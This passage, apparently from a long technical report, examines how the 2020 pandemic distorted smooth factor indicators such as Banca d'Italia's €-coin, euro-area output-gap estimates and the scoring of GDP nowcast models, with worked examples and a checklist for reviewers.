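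| Movement, in standard deviations | Total sum of squares | Part in the slow band |
|---|---|---|
| −19 in one month | 361 | 60 |
| −19, then +15 | 586 | 7 |
| +2 in each of 18 months | 72 | 67 |

A series with persistence 0.9 has variation of about 630 in the slow band over 720 ordinary months, so a mild departure lasting a year and a half adds about a tenth to that total. In a rolling sample of 241 months, it adds about a third. This added variation would be useful information about the business cycle if the recovery had moved the series in their usual proportions, but Stock and Watson found unusual dynamics until late 2022, with spending on goods and services still away from its usual pattern. Excluding only the extreme months of 2020 therefore leaves in the recovery, which affects the slow band more than those months do.

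Deleting the collapse but keeping the rebound is worse than keeping both. A rebound of +15 on its own puts 225/6, or about 38, into the slow band, whereas the collapse and rebound together put in 7. With a cut-off of about 13.5 standard deviations, the usual outlier rule would delete a collapse of 15 but keep a rebound of 12.

### Why the weights change anyway

The small figure for the collapse and rebound might suggest that an analyst can leave them in. But the weights depend on Γ as well as Γ_slow, and Γ contains all frequencies. The goods and services example shows the effect. Suppose S and H each have a variance of 1, each series also has noise with a variance of 0.2, and the sample has 720 ordinary months. Goods then fall to −5 and services to −35 in one month, as in the previous section's example, and both rebound by about four fifths of that in the next. Solving the eigenvalue problem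 gives these results, with the weights scaled to sum to one:

| Data behind the weights | Weights on goods and services | Slow share of the factor's variance, ordinary months | Factor in the month of the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 ordinary months | 0.36, 0.64 | 90% | −24 |
| With the collapse | 0.57, 0.43 | 82% | −18 |
| With the collapse and the rebound | 0.70, 0.30 | 70% | −14 |

In the pre-pandemic data, services get the larger weight because H affects them less. When the sample includes the pandemic, services look erratic and their weight falls by more than half. The new weights no longer cancel H, so the factor becomes rougher in every ordinary month, including all those before 2020. The rebound makes this worse because it adds to the total variance of services but little to the slow part.

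The last column shows a problem unrelated to estimating the weights. Even the weights from before 2020 give a factor of −24 in the month of the collapse, when the ideal filter would give about −1. The factor is a weighted average of that month's figures alone, so it isn't smoothed across neighbouring months. It is smooth in ordinary times because the weights cancel the usual fast movements, but they do not cancel one that affects the series in different proportions.

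The method may even be especially vulnerable to a lockdown. It favours series that are smooth in ordinary times, such as spending on services.

The quarterly indicator does not inherit the whole jump at once, since it sums five months of the factor. If the factor is −19 in April and +15 in May, dividing the weighted sum by nine gives these values:

| April | May | June | July | August | September |
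|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | −2.6 | −3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

This hump comes from the arithmetic of quarterly growth rates, not from filtering out fast movements. An analyst who publishes the monthly factor would see the full jump.

### What happened to €-coin

The published indicator fell much less in the spring of 2020 than this reasoning suggests, and it fell late. Banca d'Italia never revises past values of €-coin, so the published series shows what users saw at the time. The indicator was at 0.13 in March 2020 (Banca d'Italia, 2021). *In aprile €-coin è diminuito ma continua a segnalare un'espansione* (Banca d'Italia, 2021) lists values of −0.34 for April, −0.24 for May, −1.05 for June, −1.22 for July and −1.59 for August. The indicator was still at −1.45 in September, then rose to 0.11 in October.

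Euro-area GDP fell by 3.4 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and by 11.5 percent in the second, then grew by 12.3 percent in the third. A smooth indicator should not match these figures, so a fairer comparison is with their slow part. The quarterly version of the ideal filter puts a weight of 0.5 on the quarter itself and 0.32 on each neighbouring quarter. The slow part below assumes average growth of 0.3 percent in all other quarters:

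| Quarter of 2020 | GDP growth, % | Slow part, % | €-coin in the last month of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3.4 | −5.3 | 0.13 |
| Second | −11.5 | −3.0 | −1.05 |
| Third | 12.3 | 2.5 | −1.45 |

No indicator could have matched the slow part in March, because the filter calculates the first quarter using the second-quarter collapse, which had not happened yet. The filter even gives −2.1 percent for the last quarter of 2019, before the virus had any effect in Europe. The September error is harder to excuse, because €-coin still pointed to a steep decline when the economy had been growing again for months.

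Aprigliano, Emiliozzi and Lippi (2022), in *Tracking economic growth in real time during the pandemic*, write that €-coin reacted slowly and failed to track the strength of the collapse or the recovery. It had performed well in the financial and sovereign debt crises, but there were warning signals before those crises and none before the pandemic.

Publication delays probably explain some of the lateness. Banca d'Italia publishes €-coin within days of the end of the month, when the latest production figure is typically two months old. The low in the arithmetic example comes in June, and a two-month delay would shift it to August, when €-coin reached its low. This is only a guess based on the timing, and business surveys, which come out sooner, should have pulled the indicator down earlier.

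Banca d'Italia released a new version of €-coin in January 2021, with changes to the database and the estimation sample. According to an English text of the February 2022 release, on VoxEU, the new version includes more information on services because their share of the economy has grown. The old version may have fallen too little partly because it had too little information on services, the sector that lockdowns hit hardest. More services series should help €-coin track another lockdown, but they also increase the risk that the indicator jumps in the month the lockdown begins.

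Banca d'Italia's *€-coin rimane invariato in aprile* (2025) still mentions only the 2021 revision. From April 2024 to April 2025 the indicator stayed between 0.14 and 0.43, about as steady as a smooth indicator should be. Banca d'Italia still publishes it, and *€-coin è sceso in novembre* (2 December 2026) reports a fall from 0.51 in October to 0.36 in November. Past values are never revised, so those for 2020 still come from the old version. Anyone who uses the whole series as an input to another model combines two versions of the indicator and includes the errors of 2020.

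### Possible repairs and their costs

An analyst can extract smooth factors from an extended sample by adapting the treatments from the earlier sections. Giovannelli and colleagues tested none of these treatments, so the drawbacks below are inferences from how the algorithm works.

**Weights frozen before 2020.** The analyst estimates the weights and the GDP regression on data to February 2020 and applies them to all later months. This is easy and leaves the history before 2020 unchanged. The factor still jumps in the spring of 2020, and each bad month affects the quarterly indicator for four more months. From 2022 or 2023 on, frozen weights should work about as well as they did before if the old relations among the series have returned. Stock and Watson's evidence on the loadings supports this, but it gives little information about the proportions of fast movements, which the weights also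 have to cancel. If those proportions have changed, the factor will be rougher than before. The analyst can check this by comparing the factor's month-to-month changes since 2023 with those before 2020.

Each lagged covariance is an average over pairs of months. If the analyst drops the pairs that include an omitted month and averages over the rest, the spectral matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which make no sense as variances. Setting the omitted months to zero, the mean of the standardised series, avoids this. With ten omitted months out of 800, it shrinks the covariances by about 1 to 3 percent.

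The choice of which months to omit matters more for smooth factors than for an ordinary factor model. The omitted months have to include both the collapse and the rebound, and the slow band is most sensitive to the unusual months of 2021 and 2022. Omitting March 2020 to December 2022 removes 34 months, which is acceptable in a sample of 800 months but too many in one that starts in 2001.

The omitted months also have no factor. A Kalman filter would carry its last prediction forward, but a same-month average can't be computed without that month's data. If the analyst leaves the factor missing for those months, the quarterly indicator is missing for 38 months, because it needs five consecutive values. If the analyst applies the new weights to the omitted data, the jump returns.

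Subtracting an estimate of the pandemic's effect from each series before calculating the spectral density keeps the sample complete. Ng's correction is close to deleting the extreme months, March to May 2020, so it would leave most of an unusual recovery in place. Subtracting a Covid factor that stays active until 2021 or 2022 removes more of the recovery.

Such a factor may still leave a jump in the indicator. Stock and Watson's division of the collapse, with goods at −5 and services at −35, gives both series an ordinary part of −20, so their weighted average is −20 whatever the weights. To remove this jump as well, the analyst would have to subtract the Covid shock's effect on the ordinary factors. The indicator would then show no recession in 2020, which is acceptable for estimating the weights but misleading in a publication. GDP growth needs the same cleaning before the final regression,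 because otherwise the factors would have no fall to match the one in GDP.

A robust spectral estimate limits the influence of extreme values on the covariances without removing months. Capping each series at five standard deviations is simple, but it destroys the pattern across series. Goods at −5 and services at −35 both become −5, which looks like an ordinary recession. Similarly, when Barigozzi and colleagues adjusted outliers series by series in their euro-area model, the Covid factor was essentially zero and the output gap was flat, "as if nothing happened".

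Dividing every series in a month by the same number keeps the proportions between them, but scaling neighbouring months differently can distort the slow band. If the analyst divides the collapse of −19 by ten and leaves the rebound of +15 alone, the slow band receives 29, compared with 7 without any scaling. Dividing both by ten reduces it to 0.07. A method that estimates a separate scale for each month could therefore distort the slow band more than no scaling would, if it discounts the collapse much more heavily than the rebound.

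All these choices matter more when the rolling sample is short. With the twenty-year samples used in the American test, spring 2020 would stay in the estimation until 2040.

The pandemic also affects the target used to test a repair. A two-sided filter with 36 months on each side brings the spring of 2020 into the target for every month from 2017 to 2023. To keep the pandemic out of the earlier years, one can calculate the target up to February 2020 from data that end in that month, extended with forecasts. This makes the target somewhat less accurate in the last months before the pandemic.

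### The euro-area output gap

The closest existing solution is the model of Barigozzi and colleagues, which separates euro-area GDP into a slow trend (potential output) and a cycle (the output gap). It has four factors, uses most series in levels rather than growth rates, and estimates the trend as a random walk that moves very little from quarter to quarter. It does not remove fluctuations shorter than a year, so the output gap can still move sharply within a quarter. But it also has to keep 2020 from distorting slow movements, and it does so in three steps.

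The first step estimates all parameters on data to the end of 2019.

The second step applies those parameters to the full sample. Anything unusual about the pandemic then ends up in the idiosyncratic components, and their first principal component from 2020 to 2021 is the Covid factor. Barigozzi and colleagues also estimate a volatility scale for the ordinary factors in each quarter from 2020 on. It jumps from 1 to about 3.5 at the start of the pandemic and stays above 2 until the end of 2022.

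The third step subtracts the Covid factor's contribution from the data, divides the factors by the volatility scale and re-estimates all the parameters on the full sample. A quarter with a scale of 3.5 gets about one-twelfth of the normal weight in the equation for the factors' dynamics, and a quarter with a scale of 2 gets one-fourth.

Barigozzi and colleagues stop the smoother at the first quarter of 2020 and restart it from the filter's estimate for the end of 2019, so that it does not carry the collapse back into 2019. This leaves a jump in the estimated trends at that point, and they use judgement to assign the jump to the idiosyncratic components. A two-sided filter also carries the collapse backward, as seen in the −2.1 percent figure for late 2019, so a similar cut would suit the target of a smooth indicator.

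GDP fell at an annual rate of 47 percent in the second quarter of 2020. In the model, the output gap accounts for 27.2 points of that fall and the Covid factor for 15. Barigozzi and colleagues concede that 27.2 points seems dubious, and explain that the output gap covers only what the economy's usual relations can account for. Stock and Watson make the same kind of division. The Covid factor then added about 23 points in the third quarter. Its contribution shrank over the next six quarters, and was negative during restrictions and positive during reopenings.

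They do not assign the Covid factor to either potential output or the output gap, because it is unclear how far the lockdowns reduced the economy's capacity to produce. The producer of a smooth indicator must similarly decide whether the pandemic belongs in underlying growth. Publishing the pandemic's contribution separately, as they do, lets users decide.

Parts of this procedure could carry over to smooth factors. An analyst could estimate the weights on pre-2020 data, use them to isolate a Covid factor that lasts through 2021, subtract it, scale the remaining pandemic months, and then calculate the spectral density on the full sample. The volatility scale in the euro-area model stays high for almost three years, so it also reduces the influence of the recovery, which matters most for the slow band. However, the euro-area results don't show that the combination would work for same-month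 averages, and the volatility scale would have to treat the collapse and the rebound alike.

The re-estimated model also gives some reason to doubt that all the old relationships have returned. Before the pandemic, when the output gap rose by one point, the unemployment gap (the distance of unemployment from its slow trend) fell by 0.56 points. Afterwards it fell by only 0.23 points, even with the second quarter of 2020 excluded. Barigozzi and colleagues suggest that the change may be temporary, and the later estimate rests on fewer than twenty quarters. Their estimate of potential growth reached 2 percent at the end of 2022 and then declined to 0.95 percent by the third quarter of 2024, below its pre-pandemic pace, but they consider it too soon to tell whether the pandemic had a lasting effect.

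## Making and scoring forecasts after the break

Analysts usually test whether a revised model forecasts better than the old one by comparing the two models' average errors over past quarters. If those quarters include 2020, two quarters can determine which model scores better.

### How two quarters can decide a comparison

Suppose two models forecast GDP growth for 40 quarters. Model A is off by 0.5 percentage points in 38 of them and by 8 and 7 points in the other two. In the same quarters, model B is off by 0.4 points and by 8.4 and 7.3. B is more accurate in 38 of the 40 quarters, yet A has the lower root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE):

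A: √((38 × 0.5² + 8² + 7²)/40) = 1.75

B: √((38 × 0.4² + 8.4² + 7.3²)/40) = 1.80

The two extreme quarters account for 92 percent of A's sum of squared errors and 95 percent of B's. B's squared error is 0.09 lower than A's in each ordinary quarter but 10.85 higher in total over the two extreme ones, so B would need 121 ordinary quarters, or about thirty years, to make up the difference.

A significance test does not help much here. The standard test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error. The result is about −1, which is too close to zero to show a clear difference between the models, although B was better 95 percent of the time.

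This problem existed in a milder form before the pandemic. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2015), in *Realtime nowcasting with a Bayesian mixed frequency model with stochastic volatility*, found that their models' advantage over a simple autoregression shrank somewhat when they left out recessions.

### Separate periods and cumulative errors

Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, measured the effect of 2020 for the euro area. He nowcast GDP growth with one factor and five monthly indicators, and compared the results with two simple forecasts. One was the historical average of growth, and the other was an autoregression on the last two quarters. The table shows mean squared errors, without the square root:

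| Quarters | Number | Historical average | Factor model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 45 | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Recessions before 2020 | 11 | 2.15 | 0.58 | 1.96 |
| All, 2006 to 2019 | 56 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| All, 2006 to the third quarter of 2020 | 59 | 5.86 | 2.21 | 17.94 |

Over the whole period, the factor model's mean squared error was 62 percent lower than that of the historical average. In the 45 expansion quarters it was 33 percent higher, but the difference in typical errors was small, at 0.30 percentage points for the factor model and 0.26 for the historical average. Those quarters account for only 3 percent of the factor model's total squared error, so the overall figure barely reflects its accuracy in expansions.

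The autoregression became a poor benchmark once it was re-estimated on data that included the collapse. Its dynamics became explosive, and it predicted growth of −17.8 percent for the third quarter of 2020, when GDP grew by 12.7 percent. This one forecast accounts for 88 percent of its mean squared error over 59 quarters, so almost any model looks excellent in comparison.

The simplest remedy is to report results separately for the periods before, during and after the pandemic. A plot of cumulative errors gives more detail. It adds up the difference in squared errors between two models, quarter by quarter:

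Dₜ = Σ (e²_A − e²_B), summed over all quarters up to t

A steady slope means one model is consistently better, while a jump means a single quarter accounts for the difference. In the invented example, the line rises by 0.09 a quarter and then drops by 6.56 and 4.29. Siliverstovs found large jumps around the turn of 2008–2009 and in the second and third quarters of 2020 when he compared his factor model with the historical average.

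He also proposes sorting the quarters by the size of this difference, within expansions and recessions, and recalculating the relative error as each quarter is added. This shows how few quarters it takes to reverse a ranking. In the example, one quarter is enough. B's mean squared error is 36 percent below A's over the 38 ordinary quarters, 1 percent above it after adding the quarter with errors of 7 and 7.3, and 6 percent above it after adding the other unusual quarter as well.

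Siliverstovs also compared his re-estimated model with a version that kept its parameters from the end of 2019:

| Quarter of 2020 | Re-estimated | Frozen parameters | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −4.8% | −3.7% | −11.8% |
| Third | 5.1% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

He concludes that the factor model coped successfully with the pandemic data. That seems generous, since both versions missed more than half of each movement. Re-estimation cut the factor's persistence from 0.82 to 0.16 and roughly tripled the loadings. Because he fixes the variance of the factor's shocks at one, higher loadings mean a more volatile factor, and the nowcast responds more strongly to the monthly data. That helps at the end of a quarter, when most of those data are available. Forecasts further ahead depend on persistence, which may be why Schorfheide and Song found that re-estimation made theirs worse.

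### Other ways to measure errors

Measures that do not square large errors depend less on 2020. One is the Huber loss, after the statistician Peter Huber. It equals e²/2 for errors up to a threshold c and c|e| − c²/2 beyond it, so large errors count in proportion to their size. Applied to the example, these measures all reverse the ranking:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSFE, 40 quarters | 1.75 | 1.80 |
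| RMSFE, 38 ordinary quarters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute error, 40 quarters | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Median absolute error, 40 quarters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mean Huber loss with threshold 1, 40 quarters | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The right measure of forecast accuracy depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. The mean absolute error treats one miss of 8 points as no worse than sixteen misses of half a point, but a central bank may well consider the single large miss worse. The bank should choose its measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick the one that favours its own model.

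For density forecasts, which give probabilities for all outcomes, the choice matters even more. The log score depends only on the probability density at the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) is one when x is at or above y and zero otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

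Suppose two forecasters make the same errors as model A and publish normal distributions around their forecasts. One uses a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which suits the 38 ordinary quarters. The other uses 2 points, four times too wide for those quarters.

| Score | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, ordinary quarter | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Log score, quarter with an error of 8 | −128.2 | −9.6 |
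| Average log score, 40 quarters | −6.4 | −2.0 |
| Average CRPS, 40 quarters | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The wide distribution is far better by the log score but worse by the CRPS. The log score penalises a forecaster very heavily when an event they considered nearly impossible happens, which suits a user who worries about disasters. The 2020 observations also influence log scores even more than they influence squared errors. It makes sense to report both scores by period, along with how often outcomes fell inside the published intervals.

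### Which figures to use

A fair test gives the model only the data that existed when the forecast was due. Siliverstovs approximated this by taking one dataset, downloaded on 2 November 2020, and for each earlier date deleting the figures that would not yet have been published. This reproduces publication delays but not data revisions.

Revisions to both GDP and the monthly series grew after 2020. Gómez Loscos, González and Pacce (2025), in *Short-term real-time forecasting during turbulent times*, show that the first and second official estimates of Spanish growth for the second quarter of 2021 differed by nearly 2 percentage points. A model can therefore look accurate against one release and poor against the other. The analyst has to say which release the model is meant to predict and, ideally, compare its forecasts with both.

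### Correcting a forecast with the errors of the last crisis

Forecasters may not have time to rebuild a model in the middle of a shock, so they often adjust its output instead. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, tested several quick remedies on US GDP growth. They used mixed-frequency regressions, which predict a quarterly figure directly from the monthly values of an indicator such as industrial production, employment or a business survey. Their forecasts use the data available at the end of April 2020, which covered all three months of the first quarter, and run to the end of 2022.

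The unadjusted nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020 were too optimistic. Foroni and colleagues tried averaging the forecasts of many models, adding past errors to the equations, and estimating the models only on data from the financial crisis and the recovery after it. The best method was to add to each forecast an amount similar to the error that the same kind of model had made in the financial crisis and its aftermath. This adjustment brought the first-quarter nowcasts closer to the actual figure and made forecasts based on different indicators much more alike. Results for the other G7 countries were similar.

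The corrected forecasts also pointed to a much slower recovery and lasting damage to growth. This was too pessimistic for the United States, where GDP returned to its December 2019 level before the end of 2021. VoxEU's *Forecasting Covid-19 recession and recovery* bases its case for a slow recovery partly on near-zero interest rates, which would make further stimulus less effective, and on high uncertainty in both recessions. It describes the financial crisis as informative "at least for 2020Q1". That limit was well chosen, because a lockdown can end within weeks, much faster than a banking crisis.

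A small calculation shows when such a correction helps. Let b be the model's current average error (outcome minus forecast), and let σ be the standard deviation of the unpredictable part. The correction c comes from an earlier crisis and has its own random error, with standard deviation s. Then

mean squared error without correction = b² + σ²

mean squared error with correction = (b − c)² + σ² + s²

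Suppose c is −2 points and both standard deviations are 0.5:

| Situation | Current average error | RMSFE without correction | RMSFE with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse like the last one | −2 | 2.06 | 0.71 |
| Normal growth | 0 | 0.50 | 2.12 |
| Rebound | +2 | 2.06 | 4.06 |

With these numbers, the correction helps only while the uncorrected model overpredicts growth by more than 1.06 points on average, or just over half the correction. The forecaster should keep running the uncorrected model and drop the correction once that model's errors fall below about half the size of the correction, or immediately if they change sign. In 2020 the rebound came only one quarter after the deepest fall, so a rule based on several quarters of GDP data would have been too slow. Monthly data on jobs and spending can show the turn sooner.

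Foroni and colleagues warn that a correction chosen because it did well in extreme episodes may do very badly on average.

### Letting volatility or the whole model change

The Spanish study revises Spain-STING, a one-factor model that the Bank of Spain uses to nowcast GDP. Its nowcasts missed by an average of about 0.1 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and about 0.5 from the first quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2023. Gómez Loscos and colleagues did not score 2020, which they think requires other tools.

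Part of the trouble was that the old model assumed a business sentiment index, the purchasing managers' index and construction output led the factor by three months. In the lockdowns, they fell at the same time as GDP. Re-estimating the model on data to December 2022 turned the loadings on all three negative, as if better business sentiment went with a weaker economy.

Gómez Loscos and colleagues made these indicators contemporaneous, which restored the positive loadings but did little for accuracy. They also let the volatility of the factor's shocks vary over time, and dropped bank credit, whose loading had turned negative too. The next table isolates the effect of changing volatility. All three versions use the new timing and still include credit, and the figures are RMSFEs in percentage points:

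| Version | 2015–2019, first GDP estimate | 2021–2023, first GDP estimate | 2021–2023, second GDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| March–July 2020 treated as missing | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Changing volatility | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Allowing volatility to change over time did not make forecasts less accurate before the pandemic. Afterwards, it gave more accurate forecasts than treating the worst months as missing, perhaps because leaving out only five months was not enough.

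The fall from 0.85 to 0.30 is larger than the improvement over the model the bank had been using. With the new timing and constant volatility, the average absolute error was 0.67 points, compared with 0.5 for the old model. Together, the three changes cut the old model's errors by up to 50 percent when measured against the first GDP estimate and by about 10 percent against the second.

Even these gains are uncertain. With n independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error of an RMSFE is roughly 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 22 percent for ten quarters. Gómez Loscos and colleagues also chose the indicators partly by how much they reduced errors in those same ten quarters, so future gains will probably be smaller. The researchers advise caution because the period is short and the changes in the data may be temporary.

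Akbal (2024), in *Regime-Switching Factor Models and Nowcasting with Big Data*, an IMF working paper, lets more of the model change. His factor model has separate parameters for different regimes, such as expansion and recession:

Xₜ = Λ(sₜ)Fₜ + eₜ

Here sₜ is the regime in month t. The economy moves between regimes with fixed probabilities, and the model estimates from the data how likely each regime is. Loadings can therefore shift in a crisis and shift back afterwards, which a single structural break does not allow.

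Akbal compared the regime-switching model with a one-regime version of the New York Fed's original model, using US data as they stood at the time of each nowcast. The nowcasts start in January 2007, and the data run to March 2022. The regime-switching model was not substantially better in the early years but was clearly more accurate from 2013, so allowing for regime changes evidently did not reduce accuracy before 2020. The model's relative RMSFE dropped further at the onset of the pandemic.

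It is harder to tell how well the model works after the pandemic. Akbal reports a cumulative RMSFE that starts in 2007, so the errors of 2020 remain in every value after that year. He evaluates forecasts at more than 2,000 data releases, but they cover only about 60 quarters of GDP, and many are repeated attempts to predict the same few extreme quarters. The sample also contains only two recessions from which to estimate the recession regime.

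### Results that depend on the date of the nowcast

Hong reports that his model with rare large outliers reduced the RMSFE of French GDP nowcasts by 13 percent from 2005 to September 2019, and by 44 percent when he extended the test to September 2022. Both figures refer to nowcasts at the end of the quarter. At other dates the results for the extended period look very different. These are RMSFEs relative to a basic factor model, so values below one are better:

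| Date of the nowcast | Rare large outliers | t-distributed outliers | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the end of the quarter | 2.03 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| One month before | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.97 |
| End of the quarter | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| One month after | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

One model becomes four times as accurate relative to another within two months because a few quarters of 2020 dominate the figures, so the change doesn't reflect a lasting difference between the models. At the end of the quarter, the twelve quarters that Hong added account for about 96 percent of the basic model's squared errors. The hybrid with both kinds of outliers is the only version that never does worse than the basic model in this table, though it did worse when forecasting one quarter ahead.

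Hong also tested the usual outlier rule, with a stricter cut-off of five interquartile ranges. Before the pandemic, the rule made almost no difference. In the extended period, it doubled the basic model's RMSFE at the end of the quarter because it removed the figures that showed the collapse.

Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, changed the forecasting equation instead. They predict US GDP growth from factors and also from individual series, out of 76 monthly economic and 36 weekly financial ones. A penalty on the coefficients of the individual series sets most of them to zero:

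minimise Σ (yₜ − γ′Fₜ − δ′xₜ)² + λ × penalty(δ)

Here xₜ holds the individual series, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them in the model. The idea is that GDP may respond both to common movements and to events in a few particular series.

They tested the method from the first quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2022, with monthly data and GDP figures as first published. They give results for the whole period and for the part before 2020. A reader can work out the rest from these:

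RMSFE²_after = (N × RMSFE²_all − N_before × RMSFE²_before) / (N − N_before)

With 58 quarters in all and 48 before 2020, the end-of-quarter results are as follows, in percentage points of annualised growth:

| Predictors | 2008–2019 | 2008 to mid-2022 | 2020 to mid-2022, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past GDP growth only | 1.9 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Factors | 1.6 | 5.5 | 12.8 |
| Selected series | 1.4 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
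| Factors and selected series | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Before the pandemic, adding factors to the selected series raised the error by about 3 percent. From 2020, adding them cut the error by more than 60 percent, but only at the end of the quarter. Two months earlier, the combined method was no better than the selected series alone. In Beyhum and Striaukas's charts of 2020, much of the gain comes from the second and third quarters, which the combined method nowcast closely. The figures do not show whether the combined method has any advantage in a normal quarter after the pandemic.

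The estimated factors were not essential either. Beyhum and Striaukas got almost the same end-of-quarter results in both periods when they replaced the factors with the published ADS index.

### Rankings that reverse between crises

A model that handles one crisis well may fail in the next. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, provide unusually clear evidence because they score two crises separately. Their vector autoregression covers 20 quarterly US series and includes three factors. It also lets volatility affect the level of each series:

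yₜ = past values + Bfₜ + βσₜ + σₜεₜ

σₜ is the current volatility of the series, and β is its effect on the level. For GDP and industrial production β is negative, so growth tends to be lower when volatility is high.

One version has dynamic factors, and the other has static factors with no persistence. The table shows how much each version reduced squared errors in forecasts one quarter ahead, compared with a large vector autoregression with changing volatility. Negative numbers mean larger errors.

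| Series and version | Normal quarters since 2000 | 2008–2009 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, dynamic factors | 6% | −14% | −12% |
| GDP, static factors | −6% | −119% | 6% |
| Industrial production, dynamic factors | −23% | 0% | −25% |
| Industrial production, static factors | −62% | −88% | 9% |
| Federal funds rate, dynamic factors | −36% | 52% | 46% |
| Federal funds rate, static factors | −54% | 46% | 58% |

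For GDP and industrial production, static factors forecast somewhat better than the benchmark in the pandemic but far worse in the financial crisis. This is probably because the 2008 slump lasted, so a model needed persistence to predict the next quarter, while the 2020 collapse reversed almost at once. An analyst who chose between the versions using only the pandemic results would have picked static factors, which failed in the more ordinary recession.

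The effect of volatility on the level, which gives the model its name, accounts for little of the difference between these forecasts and the benchmark. With dynamic factors, leaving this effect out changes the GDP figures from 6, −14 and −12 percent to 7, −16 and −12 percent.

Models based on regression trees don't assume that responses are proportional. A tree splits the data by rules, such as whether new unemployment claims exceed a certain number, and gives each group its own prediction. Adding up many small trees produces a flexible curve. Florian Huber and co-authors used such trees in a mixed-frequency vector autoregression to produce monthly nowcasts of GDP. According to *Testing big data in a big crisis*, they consider the model particularly suited to extreme values.

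Trees are attractive because they can put April 2020 in a group of its own, where it hardly affects the predictions for ordinary months. But simple trees cannot extrapolate. If claims never exceeded 700,000 in the estimation sample, a tree treats 6 million much like 700,000. This prevents absurd forecasts, such as a fall in output of more than 100 percent, but it may also make the model underestimate the first month of a new kind of crisis.

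### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer of a forecast comparison that includes 2020 can ask for the following:

- **The individual errors for 2020 and 2021.** With these, anyone can recalculate the ranking without the two or three largest. If the authors give only overall and pre-pandemic RMSFEs, the formula above recovers the rest.
- **The benchmark's own errors.** A gain of 60 percent means little if the benchmark predicted a second collapse in the middle of the rebound.
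- **Results at every nowcast date.** Large swings from one month to the next suggest that a few quarters are driving the averages.
- **The order of events.** Authors who chose the indicators, the exclusion window or the number of factors after seeing the test quarters should repeat the test on later ones.
- **The data vintage and the GDP release.** If the test uses revised data, the model had information that a forecaster would have lacked.
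- **The width of the intervals as well as their coverage.** Very wide intervals contain nearly every outcome and are of little use in a normal quarter.
- **Any adjustment by hand.** The uncorrected forecast should appear beside the corrected one, with the rule for ending the correction.
- **A comparison with the old model on recent quarters, with its parameters frozen before 2020.** It costs little to run. If the revised model cannot beat it on data since 2023, the case for the revision rests on how it would handle another shock.
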